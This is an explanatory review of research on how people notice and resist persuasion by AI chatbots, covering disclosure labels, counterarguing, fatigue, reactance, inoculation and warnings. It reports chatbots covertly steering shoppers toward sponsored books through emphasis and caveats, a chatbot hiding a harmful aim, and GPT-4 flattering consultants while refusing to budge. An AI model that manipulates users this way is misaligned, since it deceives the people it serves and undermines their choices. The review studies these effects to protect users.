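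The chatbots' methods help explain this. They described books that were not sponsored briefly and flatly, and added caveats and warnings, as in the example of the novel with the slow middle. Of the eleven strategies that Salvi and colleagues tracked, these two were most strongly linked to whether people chose a sponsored book. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. A reader can spot exaggerated praise in a single description, but has to compare several to see that one book got more words and fewer warnings.

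Hiding the aim made the chatbot less effective here too. People would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time by chance, so the open persuader added about 41 percentage points and the hidden one about 21. Hiding the aim also cut the detection score by about half. Still, the hidden chatbot got nearly twice as many people to choose a sponsored book as the search engine did.

### Whether disclosing the aim helps

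The "Sponsored" labels doubled the detection score, but the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 percentage points. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 12 points, so the experiment does not show that labels are useless. The detection score of 35.1% may also understate what people knew. Someone who has read a warning and seen the label may not consider a promotion biased when the shop has openly declared it, and would then score zero.

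Participants also had little reason to resist. The book was a gift, and the researchers had chosen the sponsored titles at random, so on average they were as good as the others. When participants later learned the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, the share who preferred their book to a dollar in cash fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions. Only about a third had initially wanted to keep their book, so roughly one in seven of that group changed their minds. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels from the start. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the labels identified certain products as sponsored but didn't make clear that the chatbot's descriptions were meant to persuade.

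Stating the chatbot's purpose directly had a clearer effect in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tested a campaign's chatbot on a policy question. Participants who learned its purpose moved 6.83 points less (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). That reduction is about half the size of the shift of about 14 points that unrestricted AI produced in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

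The participants' answers fit Friestad and Wright's model. Those who knew the chatbot's purpose were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. They also reported more counterarguing and rated the conversation as more manipulative and the chatbot as colder. The disclosure did not work simply by making people leave early, and it worked about equally well whatever they had thought of the policy at the start. Disclosing the purpose also damaged their opinion of the campaign, but disclosing only that the chatbot was an AI did not, so campaigns have a reason to prefer the less useful disclosure.

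The two experiments conflict less than they first appear to, since a 12-point reduction in the bookshop would have been a substantial benefit. They also used different subjects and measures. Together they suggest that users can become aware of a chatbot's aim when someone states it plainly, but that few work it out themselves when the persuasion is part of advice they asked for.

### Knowing which claims are false

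A user who knows that a chatbot is arguing for one side still has to decide which of its statements to believe. In the experiments with expert persuaders, listeners rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between this rating and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, which means that accuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion.

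People tended to feel they had learned more when a conversation contained more inaccurate claims, and this association was as strong as the one for accurate claims. The numbers of inaccurate and accurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion.

The correlation imperfectly measures how well people spot errors, because the question was about lying, and a listener may think a figure is wrong without suspecting deceit. Errors in the fact-checking would also weaken the correlation. But neither problem easily explains why false claims left people feeling just as well informed.

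Topic knowledge is the natural defence against a false claim. It helped the quiz participants described earlier, who relied less on Claude after it argued against an answer they were sure of. Most people lack it on most subjects, which is often why they ask a chatbot. They can still use agent knowledge, for example by distrusting every figure from a chatbot that is arguing a case, but then they discount the true figures along with the false ones.

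The chatbots steered the bookshop's customers mostly through emphasis. Fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in the others, so better fact-checking would have helped customers little. A customer who checked every sentence could have found nothing false and still bought the sponsored book.

### Noticing persuasion and agreeing anyway

In the overt conversation about basic income, people had little doubt that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still persuaded many of them. Recognising an attempt at persuasion does not by itself stop it from working. Jurors know that a barrister is paid to argue one side, but they listen because the argument may be good.

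Noticing persuasion can even help the persuader. Isaac and Grayson (2017), in *Beyond Skepticism*, found that thinking about persuasion can make people trust a persuader more when the persuader uses a tactic they consider credible. A chatbot that links to its sources might benefit, because users who wonder whether it is persuading them may see the links as a sign of honesty. Some of the bookshop chatbots similarly presented the "Sponsored" label as a sign that a book was good or relevant.

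The man at the pharmacy knew by the second reply what the chatbot was trying to get him to do, but knowing this did not get him his tablets any sooner. When persistence works by wearing people down, recognizing it does not give them a way out.

Shoppers may be protected more reliably by a habit of adding a short request to their prompts than by trying to notice when a chatbot is steering them. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year. The paper tested twelve models that were instructed to steer users toward sponsored products, and looked for requests an ordinary user could type to prevent this. The most effective short request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models,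 and to zero in two OpenAI models.

A shopper who always makes such a request does not have to notice any steering. However, the tests involved no human shoppers, and an operator that learned of the trick could write instructions to get around it. The trick also works best when the user is choosing between products that can be compared side by side. Someone hearing one side of a political argument would have to realise that the other side was missing and ask for it.

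## How people resist during a conversation, and whether tiredness weakens them

A person who hears only one side of an argument can supply some of the other side herself. Suppose a phone company's chatbot tells a customer that a two-year contract would save her £4 a month. She thinks, "But I may move abroad in the spring, and then I'd be paying for a phone I can't use." Psychologists call this counterarguing, whether or not she types the objection.

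Counterarguing takes a motive, some ability and a little time. The customer has a motive because her money is at stake, and she has the ability because she knows her plans. If the chatbot had talked about the resale value of handsets, she might not have known enough to object. She also needs a few free seconds to connect the contract with the move before she starts on the next claim.

Knowing more about the issue seems to have helped listeners resist AI a little in the experiments with expert persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated AI's lead over human persuaders at 7.0 points for listeners at the 25th percentile of knowledge about the issue and 5.4 points for those at the 75th. It is less clear whether having a motive to resist helped. AI's lead was larger among listeners who began further from its position, although they had more reason to object. This may be partly because people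 who already agreed had less room to move.

### Distraction helps weak arguments and harms strong ones

Petty, Wells and Brock (1976), in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, showed that distraction can help or hinder a persuader, depending on the argument. Persuasion researchers had previously thought that it simply helped, by interrupting the listener's objections. In the experiment, students listened to a recorded message about tuition fees, with arguments that were either easy or hard to refute, while noting where an X flashed on a screen. For some students the X never appeared, and for others it flashed as often as every three seconds.

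Distraction made the weak arguments more persuasive and the strong ones less persuasive. An undistracted student notices the flaws in a weak argument and works out why a strong one is right, and the flashing X interrupted both kinds of thought.

Overloading a listener therefore does not always help the persuader. The pharmacy chatbot had a strong case, since quitting smoking would do the man a lot of good. If its best reason was in the middle of 250 words that he skimmed, the length made the message less persuasive. Overloading does help a chatbot that sells a useless supplement, because a customer who stops to think will probably say no.

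Unlike a flashing X, the extra arguments in a long reply may persuade people as well as take up their attention. They can even persuade people who hardly read them. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Petty and Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. Students whom the exam would not affect agreed more when they saw nine, even if the nine were weak. Students who might have to sit the exam paid attention to quality, and additional weak arguments did not persuade them.

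One possible reason AI gained from long, fast replies in Hackenburg's experiments is that any listeners with no personal stake in a policy took a long list of claims as a sign of a good case. A customer deciding about her own money might respond differently to the same list.

### Whether resistance runs out like fuel

Many people believe that saying no repeatedly wears down the ability to say no. Eric Knowles and Jay Linn developed this idea systematically in *Resistance and Persuasion* (2004), a book they edited. They distinguished strategies that make an offer more attractive from strategies that reduce the listener's reluctance, which included using that reluctance up. In their work with political advertisements, sceptical viewers criticised an advertisement less when it came last in a series than when it came first. On this account, a chatbot could make several requests that were likely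 to be refused before making the one that mattered.

Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007), in *Resistance to Persuasion as Self-Regulation*, linked resistance to ego depletion, the theory that all self-control draws on one limited resource, which runs low with use and recovers with rest. Students crossed out letters in a text, following either a simple rule or a demanding one. They then read a message supporting a policy they were likely to oppose. Students who had followed the demanding rule resisted the message less, particularly when its arguments were weak.

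That looks like the result of the distraction experiment, except that participants finished the letter task before they began to read. The fuel theory depends on the effect of one task carrying over to the next. It implies that a woman who has spent the morning arguing with her insurer's chatbot will be easier for the phone company's chatbot to persuade in the afternoon.

The ego-depletion theory had plenty of support in 2007. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* describes a later meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) that covered 198 tests from 83 studies and found a medium to large effect. Researchers then ran much bigger tests, fixing their methods and analyses in advance. Hagger and colleagues (2016) coordinated the first, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. Vohs and colleagues (2021) coordinated the second,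 *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*.

| Evidence | Size | Effect of earlier self-control (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis of published studies | 198 tests | 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.67) |
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | 2,141 people, 23 laboratories | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.15) |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 3,531 people, 36 laboratories | 0.06 (not statistically significant) |

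An effect of 0.62 would mean that the average rested person outperforms about 73% of people who have just exercised self-control. With an effect of 0.04 or 0.06, the figure is about 52%, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Publication bias probably explains much of the difference. A small study that finds a striking effect is more likely to be published than one that finds nothing, so the average of published studies is too high. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), who produced the 0.62 estimate, acknowledge in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* that another team's correction for this bias brought the estimate close to zero. *Ego Depletion in Real-Time* lists further analyses that reached the same conclusion. A separate meta-analysis that used stricter criteria and included unpublished work found a reliable effect only on standardised test scores.

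Defenders of the theory have criticised the replications. In a commentary with the same main title as the study, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Dang (2016) points out that participants in the original letter task first got into the habit of crossing out every *e*, and then had to stop themselves when the rule changed. The 23 laboratories skipped the first stage, so their participants had no habit to resist and may have needed little self-control.

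This complaint about one task is reasonable, but studies using other tasks have not supported the theory. *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences* (Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues, 2016) used a different and very common task, in which people watch a video while controlling their attention, and still found no drop in performance. Vohs and colleagues let each laboratory choose between two procedures. Their data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of the size they had expected.

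Another defense of ego depletion is that effort weakens self-control only in people who believe willpower is limited. The original evidence came from 60 people, and Carruth, Ramos and Miyake call it statistically shaky in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?* (2023). Vohs and colleagues found no sign that such beliefs mattered. They did find hints of a larger effect among participants who reported more fatigue, but only in an exploratory analysis.

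A few minutes of crossing out letters may not tire anyone. Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski (2019) thought a fair test needed a much longer task, and used an hour of continuous effort in *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions*. They may be right, but this does little to support the case against chatbots, since the median conversation in Hackenburg's experiments on political issues lasted 14 minutes.

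Neither of the large replications measured persuasion, so they do not directly contradict Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann, but they do undermine the general theory that made the result plausible. The viewers in Knowles and Linn's work may also have stopped criticising because they were bored, or because the last advertisement looked good compared with the earlier ones. Large experiments that measure persuasion are needed before claiming that chatbots exhaust people's willpower.

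### Too little time and room to think

People can run short of time and working memory even when they have enough willpower. Working memory holds what someone is thinking about at the moment, and psychologists usually estimate its capacity at about four items. At full speed, the AI in Hackenburg's experiments made about 37 fact-checkable claims over 6.5 turns, or nearly six per reply. The slowed AI made about two per reply. A reader can keep two claims in mind while looking for objections to both, but by the end of six she will probably have forgotten the first. She can reread it on her screen, but that takes time.

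This explanation does not depend on the disputed theory, and it makes different predictions. A shortage of working memory lasts only as long as the load does, so the customer who argued with her insurer in the morning should be as hard to persuade in the afternoon as anyone else. A pause during the conversation should also help her at once. Later experiments on distraction support the prediction about pauses, because distraction no longer blurred the difference between strong and weak arguments when people had more time to think about the message.

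If willpower ran out, chatbots would need a daily limit on how long they could press someone, with rest periods between attempts. If the problem is too much to think about at once, shorter replies and a chance to reread them would help more. Rest periods would still be useful because they would let the customer ask a friend about the contract.

The man at the pharmacy fits neither account very well. He understood the offer and had his objection ready from the start. He typed "Fine" because he expected another 250 words if he refused again, and a rested person might have done the same. Tiredness in the ordinary sense of wanting to be finished can change what people agree to without weakening any mental capacity.

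### Why pressing harder can fail

A persistent persuader also creates resistance. Jack Brehm proposed in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966) that when people feel their freedom to choose is threatened, they want to restore it, often by doing the opposite of what the persuader wants. A listener who was undecided about the stop-smoking course at the first request may be firmly against it by the fourth.

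Reactance depends heavily on wording. Guéguen and Pascual (2000) had someone ask passers-by in France for bus fare. About 10% gave money when simply asked, and 47.5% did when also told they were free to accept or refuse. A chatbot can easily add such a sentence to every message and never sound irritated, so it may provoke less reactance than a human who presses just as often. But the sentence has to be believable, and "It's entirely up to you" will not reassure a man who has to continue the conversation to get his tablets.

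His case also shows why agreement is a poor measure of reactance. Refusing would normally restore his freedom, but here it brings another message, so he may sign up and then skip the course, or move his prescriptions to another pharmacy. The operator would still record him as a success.

Repeating a message can make it more persuasive, but only up to a point. Cacioppo and Petty (1979), in *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*, played students the same recorded message one, three or five times. Agreement rose from one hearing to three and fell by the fifth, while the number of objections fell and then rose. The students remembered more of the arguments the more often they heard them, so forgetting cannot explain the fall in agreement.

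Cacioppo and Petty proposed that the first repetitions give people time to understand the arguments, while later ones bore and irritate them, so they start looking for faults. Their 1989 results on argument quality fit the first part of this explanation. Hearing a message three times instead of once made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so.

Hearing the same recording five times in a row would be tedious for anyone. A chatbot can vary its argument each time, which should delay the tedium. This is less likely to prevent reactance, because a listener who wants to be left alone is reacting to the request, which stays the same even when the reasons change.

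Repeating a statement has a different effect from repeating a request. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students, in three sessions two weeks apart, to rate how likely plausible trivia statements were to be true. The students gave higher ratings to statements they had seen before, whether those statements were true or false. This is called the illusory truth effect, and the usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people mistake the ease for accuracy. Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated statements up to 27 times and found that belief kept rising, but the second encounter raised it most and later ones added less and less.

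The two findings are compatible because nobody was trying to persuade people of the trivia. Koch and Zerback (2013) found that when a persuasive text repeated a statement, familiarity made the statement more credible, but readers also took the repetition as an attempt to persuade them and trusted the source less.

A persistent chatbot could therefore fail to win its main argument but still convince the listener of its background claims. Someone who refuses the course four times may still leave believing the relapse rate the chatbot cited each time. This makes repeated false claims more worrying than repeated requests, since a listener busy refusing the request has little reason to examine the figure.

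*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) analyses four weekly conversations from the *Talk2AI* project and reports that people's convictions stayed partly anchored to their first opinions, even after a month of repeated argument. The people who reported more change tended to be those who trusted AI more, but also those who most enjoy effortful thinking, whom one might expect to argue back the most. Thinking hard can help a persuader if the arguments are good, as it did for the undistracted students in 1976, but about one in six of the messages in these conversations, from people and models alike, contained fallacious reasoning.

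### People argue less with an AI

A listener's motive to object may depend on whether they think they are talking to a person or an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments conducted with S. Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever view the person had started with.

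People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their views more. Their messages contained less open disagreement, fewer negations, fewer words like "but" and "however", and fewer reasons for their own position. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said an AI could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded. Changing another person's mind is satisfying, and people saw little point in trying to change a program's position.

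The missing arguments matter because people partly persuade themselves when they argue. Someone who replies "Yes, but it's easier to get motivated in the morning" has found another reason to keep her opinion. If she says nothing, she has one less reason to keep it, even though her reply wouldn't have affected the chatbot.

Tomaino also reports three ways to shrink or remove the AI's advantage. The researchers told some participants that the AI could change its position, and gave others the goal of persuading it. Both groups argued more, and the advantage shrank. It disappeared when people received a message they could not answer. This could explain why labels on AI-written policy messages made no difference in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, where participants only read the messages.

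However, another experiment with real conversations did not find the same pattern. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held with an AI that used evidence to argue against it. The researchers presented the AI to some people as an AI tool and to others as a human expert. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the change in belief did not depend on whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

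The human in that experiment was an expert, and people may see as little point in trying to change an expert's mind as a program's. The wish to argue may also have mattered less because the subject was a question of fact, and fewer people can answer a detailed rebuttal about a historical event than can defend a preference for morning exercise. Tomaino's effect is best established for everyday opinions and human partners of equal standing. Everyday opinions cover a lot of what people ask chatbots about, including where to travel and what to buy.

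The effect cannot straightforwardly explain AI's lead over expert persuaders, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell listeners whether their partner was a person or an AI. Listeners could guess, though, and a long reply in under a second is a strong clue. This makes the experiment that slowed the AI down harder to interpret. The slowed AI seemed more human to listeners, and if people argue more with a partner they take for a person, that may explain some of its lost persuasiveness, rather than its making fewer claims or giving listeners more time.

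When an operator has told an AI to persuade, people are also fairly accurate in believing that it will not budge. In one of the earlier experiments, the AI never conceded. An operator could make users argue more by saying that its chatbot is open to persuasion, but this would be false if the chatbot had been told never to concede. A user can get some of the same protection by deciding to argue for her own sake.

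### What happens when people do argue back

When people argue with a chatbot, it can respond with more persuasion. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues. The researchers recorded 72 management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The consultants wrote 4,339 prompts, about 60 each, and used many of them to question GPT-4's recommendation or ask it to justify itself.

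When consultants first challenged GPT-4's recommendation, it responded with more statistics in support. When they challenged it further, it apologized, flattered them and promised transparency, but did not change the recommendation. Its later replies used a wider range of appeals, including claims of credibility, restated logic and talk of what "we" could achieve. GPT-4 might tell a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" and then defend the same brand.

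Nobody had asked GPT-4 to persuade anyone. The researchers attribute the behaviour to training that makes models engaging, which is possible, but observing conversations cannot establish it. The problem they describe is that GPT-4 defended wrong suggestions as well as right ones, and that its tone grew more persuasive without its arguments improving. Firmness alone does not prove that something has gone wrong, because a model that has chosen the right brand should defend it rather than abandon it at the first objection.

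Walsh quotes Randazzo as saying that a person may accept the output after being persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough". The study is better evidence of what GPT-4 wrote than of how often people were persuaded or worn down. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may respond to challenges differently.

For listeners with limited attention, the pattern makes objecting more work, because each challenge produces another page of figures to check, all from the source they doubt. The researchers advise checking facts outside the chat and asking for neutral, academic answers. For organisations, they suggest "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the first one's output. All three let people keep questioning a recommendation without having to win an argument with the system that produced it.

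An objection can protect the person who makes it even if the chatbot evades it. The phone customer who is moving abroad can turn down a two-year contract without the chatbot admitting that it is wrong for her, as long as she remembers the move when she decides.

### Why hurried agreement should fade sooner

Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether AI's long, rapid messages gave people less chance to evaluate and argue against its claims than the shorter, slower messages from humans did. If so, the opinions that AI changed should have been less durable, because earlier research found that attitudes tend to last longer when people have thought carefully about the arguments behind them.

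The follow-up survey did not show this. Five to ten months later, AI had kept about 14% of its original effect and human persuaders about 5%. The researchers therefore see the result as complicating the idea that AI succeeded by crowding out counterarguments.

This is only a mild complication, because so little of the effects was left to compare. The confidence intervals imply that between 3% and 26% of AI's original effect remained, and at most 26%, and possibly none, of the human persuaders' effect. The data are compatible with AI's effects fading faster than the human persuaders', more slowly, or at the same rate. The survey was also not part of the experiments' original plan.

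Speed may also have both given listeners less time to object to each claim and left them with more reasons that they found convincing and remembered. Transcripts alone cannot separate these effects, since they contain only the objections that people typed. Cacioppo and Petty asked their students to write down what they had been thinking while they listened. Asking people to do the same after a fast or slow conversation with a chatbot would show whether speed had suppressed their objections or whether they had objected silently and changed their minds anyway.

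## Preparing people in advance with warnings and inoculation

People who expect a persuasive conversation can work out objections beforehand, when nothing else needs their attention. William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first study of this kind of preparation in 1961. They called it inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. Someone who has seen a weakened form of an attack and its refutation should resist the full-strength attack better later.

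### How inoculation works

McGuire thought people's most vulnerable beliefs were those they had never heard challenged. The experiment in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) therefore used health advice that nearly all students accepted, such as seeing a doctor once a year.

Students first read a warning that, although the advice was obviously right, people sometimes made misguided attacks on it. They then read about two of these attacks, such as the claim that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities, with a paragraph refuting each. Finally, they read a 600-word attack that made either the same two arguments at full strength or two new ones, such as that check-ups make people hypochondriacs.

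On a 15-point scale, belief in the advice averaged 12.4 without an attack and 9.9 after an attack with no preparation. Among students who had read refutations beforehand, belief averaged 12.2 when the attack used the refuted arguments but 10.0 when it used new ones. Students who had also read reasons in favour of the advice averaged 11.3 after an attack with new arguments, so the combination prevented about half the drop.

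In earlier experiments, which had left two days or a week between the refutation and the attack, refutation alone did protect against new arguments. McGuire suspected that people needed the time to think of their own supporting reasons.

McGuire's students only had to read the refutations, so this was a passive defence. In an active defence, people produce their own counterarguments, as *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* explains. This takes more effort, but it lets people practise what they have to do in a real conversation. A chatbot can act as the practice partner, which *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* tested with 65 people.

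### Teaching techniques instead of answers

People can refute arguments in advance only if they know what those arguments will be. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, instead taught people to recognise manipulation techniques. They made five 90-second videos, each about one technique, such as emotionally manipulative language or the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. Each video warns viewers about the technique, explains what is wrong with it and gives harmless, funny examples.

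Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, they asked some viewers which technique a headline used. One headline presented better education and less street crime as the only two options. Across 22,632 responses, people who had seen a video answered correctly slightly more often than similar people who had not. The effect size (h = 0.09) corresponds to a difference of at most 4.5 percentage points, and was just below 0.10, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The advertisements cost about five cents a view, so even this small effect might be worthwhile.

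However, the question itself prompted people to look for a technique. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested training about emotional language with 3,881 people in a realistic feed and found it ineffective. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies in which training made people better at recognising emotional manipulation, but helped them tell true from false only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy.

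Another objection is that training may just make people distrust everything. Suppose a woman believes eight of ten true headlines and five of ten false ones. If training reduces these numbers to six and three, she is more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. Her judgement has improved if she still believes eight true headlines but only three false ones. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, also cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, found that inoculation improved judgement without causing general distrust. This answers the objection well for headlines and posts, which most of these experiments used.

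### How long protection lasts

In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed people for about a month in five experiments with 11,759 participants. In one experiment, people read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are causing global warming. Their estimate of the scientific consensus fell by about 5 percentage points if they had no preparation, but rose by about 7 if they had read an inoculation message right before the petition, presumably because the message also taught them what the consensus was.

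The message's effect was 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. For people who reread the message after about eight days as a booster, the effect at 29 days was 0.48, but the difference between one reading and two was not statistically significant. An online game in which players spread fake news to learn how it works had a similar initial effect, 0.78, but no reliable effect by day nine, and a booster game did not restore it. The videos could remain effective for a month.

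How well people remembered the training best predicted how long it worked. The second reading improved their memory but not their motivation to resist. This favours warning chatbot users at the start of the conversation, so that they don't have to remember the warning for weeks.

### When the persuader can answer back

McGuire's attack was a fixed text, but a chatbot can respond to a refutation by changing its argument. Suppose a man buying a washing machine expects the shop's chatbot to offer him a three-year repair plan for £120. He guesses it will say repairs are expensive, so he prepares an answer. A repair costs about £150 and one machine in five needs one within three years, so without the plan he would spend £30 on average.

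The chatbot offers the plan, he gives his answer, and it agrees with his figures. It then makes three new claims. The plan covers accidental damage, which the manufacturer's guarantee does not. Customers with the plan get an engineer within two days instead of two weeks. The plan will cost £160 if he buys it later. All three claims are true, and he has no prepared answer to any of them, like McGuire's students when the attack used new arguments.

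Training him to spot manipulative techniques wouldn't help much either, because the chatbot used no emotional language or false dichotomy. Chatbots often persuade with facts, as Hackenburg's did, so a listener who has learned to look for tricks may find none. The man needs to remember that the chatbot is choosing which facts to mention. He also needs a way to judge the plan that doesn't depend on predicting the chatbot's arguments.

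He could have worked out such a test at home. The plan costs £90 more than he expects to spend on repairs, so its other benefits have to be worth at least £90 to him. Accident cover and faster repairs count towards that £90, but the later price of £160 is irrelevant. If he has a toddler who puts toys in the machine, he may be right to buy the plan. With this test, he can still be persuaded by good reasons, but he has less to think about during the conversation.

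### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

Most recent experiments on preparing people for AI persuasion test warnings or general training. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people that a prompt can make a chatbot persuade or manipulate, and that chatbots "may present information in a biased or selective way". Participants then discussed housing policy or another political question with a chatbot that argued for one side. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* went further by using a card that quoted the campaign chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to conceal its goal.

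DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, told some Americans that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had people act as a language model being trained, including by producing persuasive messages, while a comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then asked participants for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them without stating a cause, or recommended hotels. Poonsiriwong and colleagues briefed people on five manipulative patterns, including flattery and favouring a brand, before they planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used all five.

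| Preparation | Participants | Result compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that chatbots may persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | 3,208 | 48% less attitude change (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) |
| Card quoting the chatbot's instructions (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) | 1,500 | Shift of 6.3 points instead of 12.6 |
| Warning of bias against the user's party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 2,144 | 28% less persuasion (16% to 40%) |
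| Role-play as a language model (Fan and colleagues) | 274 | Odds of paying or choosing the promoted hotel 42% lower (4% to 65%) |
| Briefing on manipulative patterns (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | 150 | Followed 60% of the steered suggestions instead of 72% (not statistically significant) |

The two experiments with the largest reductions suggest that a short, plain warning can roughly halve the effect of one conversation. The reduction may be small in points, though. Attitudes in Orchinik and Rand's control groups moved by only about 8 points, and when they pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning prevented about 2 points of change. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for added no detectable protection. The bookshop's warning and labels had no clear effect on what people chose.

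Warnings seem to work partly by making people argue. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, participants who got the stronger warning, which showed them the campaign chatbot's instructions, argued more and wrote more, sending an average of 3.4 messages instead of 3.0. A warning may therefore protect people's opinions while taking more of their time, which would matter more with a chatbot that keeps replying.

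The objection about distrust is harder to answer here than it was for headlines. DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT to remain truthful while arguing against beliefs that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, 34% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22% after the stronger warning. The warning made people less likely to give up a misconception, and it slightly lowered their trust in AI chatbots. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in trust in AI, but their experiments do not show whether warned people still accepted good arguments while rejecting bad ones.

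Fan and colleagues found tentative evidence that training can be more selective. After the role-play, fewer people agreed to each kind of request, including the donation to charity. But among those who paid, people who had done the role-play gave the charity more than the comparison group did ($72 against $63 on average) and gave the chatbot with no stated cause less ($43 against $61). These averages are weak evidence because they come from small groups of people who had already agreed. People also rated their own AI literacy higher after the role-play, but these ratings did not explain why they resisted more.

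Warnings during the conversation look promising too. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. After the third reply, the screen began marking manipulative messages and explaining the tactics for about half of them. The beliefs of people who saw these warnings moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 points for the others. However, the system identified the tactics using the chatbot's own plan. When a separate AI labeled tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly matched those of human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other.

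Poonsiriwong and colleagues also tested warnings during the conversation. An animated dog barked when a separate AI detected a manipulative pattern. People who could dismiss the dog's message followed 54% of the steered suggestions, compared with 72% in the control group, and this was the only significant improvement. People who had to write a reply to each warning followed 63%, so making them reflect did not clearly help. With 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show that a warning during the conversation works better than a briefing beforehand.

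The evidence on inoculation in McGuire's sense is thin. None of these experiments gave people a weakened version of the chatbot's case with a refutation, then let the chatbot respond. *Just the Facts* (2026) provides the closest evidence. People who had already heard weak arguments against a conspiracy theory they believed tended to change their minds less when an AI argued against it. That correlation is equivocal, and the earlier exposure would have protected a belief that was probably false. The experiments also don't show whether a warning still works by the tenth conversation, when users may have learned to ignore it.

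### Defences that spare attention

A chatbot operator that wants to persuade users has little reason to warn them, but users can prepare without its help. The evidence for the methods they can use is mostly indirect.

*Deciding in advance what would change one's mind* lets people do the hardest thinking when nobody is arguing with them. The washing-machine buyer's £90 test is an example. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on faulty AI recommendations when the interface stopped them from accepting the advice automatically, for instance by making them commit to a judgement before they saw the AI's. They also cite a study of psychiatric risk decisions in which three such measures failed. People need to know what the conversation will be about to use this method, and a badly chosen test can make them reject a good reason they had not thought of.

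*A time limit* is easier to set because it works for any subject. It limits how much attention a chatbot can take, but may do little to limit persuasion. In the small experiment by Moore and colleagues, opinions moved mostly in the first replies, and Smith and colleagues found no relation between the length of a conversation and how far beliefs moved. But all the conversations in the Smith study had seven to ten messages, so it could not compare short conversations with very long ones. A time limit should do more to keep users from being worn down, provided they can leave without losing what they came for.

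*Waiting before acting* takes almost no attention. Much of AI's effect on political attitudes disappears within a month, so it is useful to check whether a purchase or donation still seems right after a wait. These experiments did not measure how much of the effect fades overnight, which is a more realistic wait for most purchases. Research on computer security, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, found that interfaces that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. The law already requires a wait for some sales. Waiting does not help with beliefs that never lead to a decision, and people can forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

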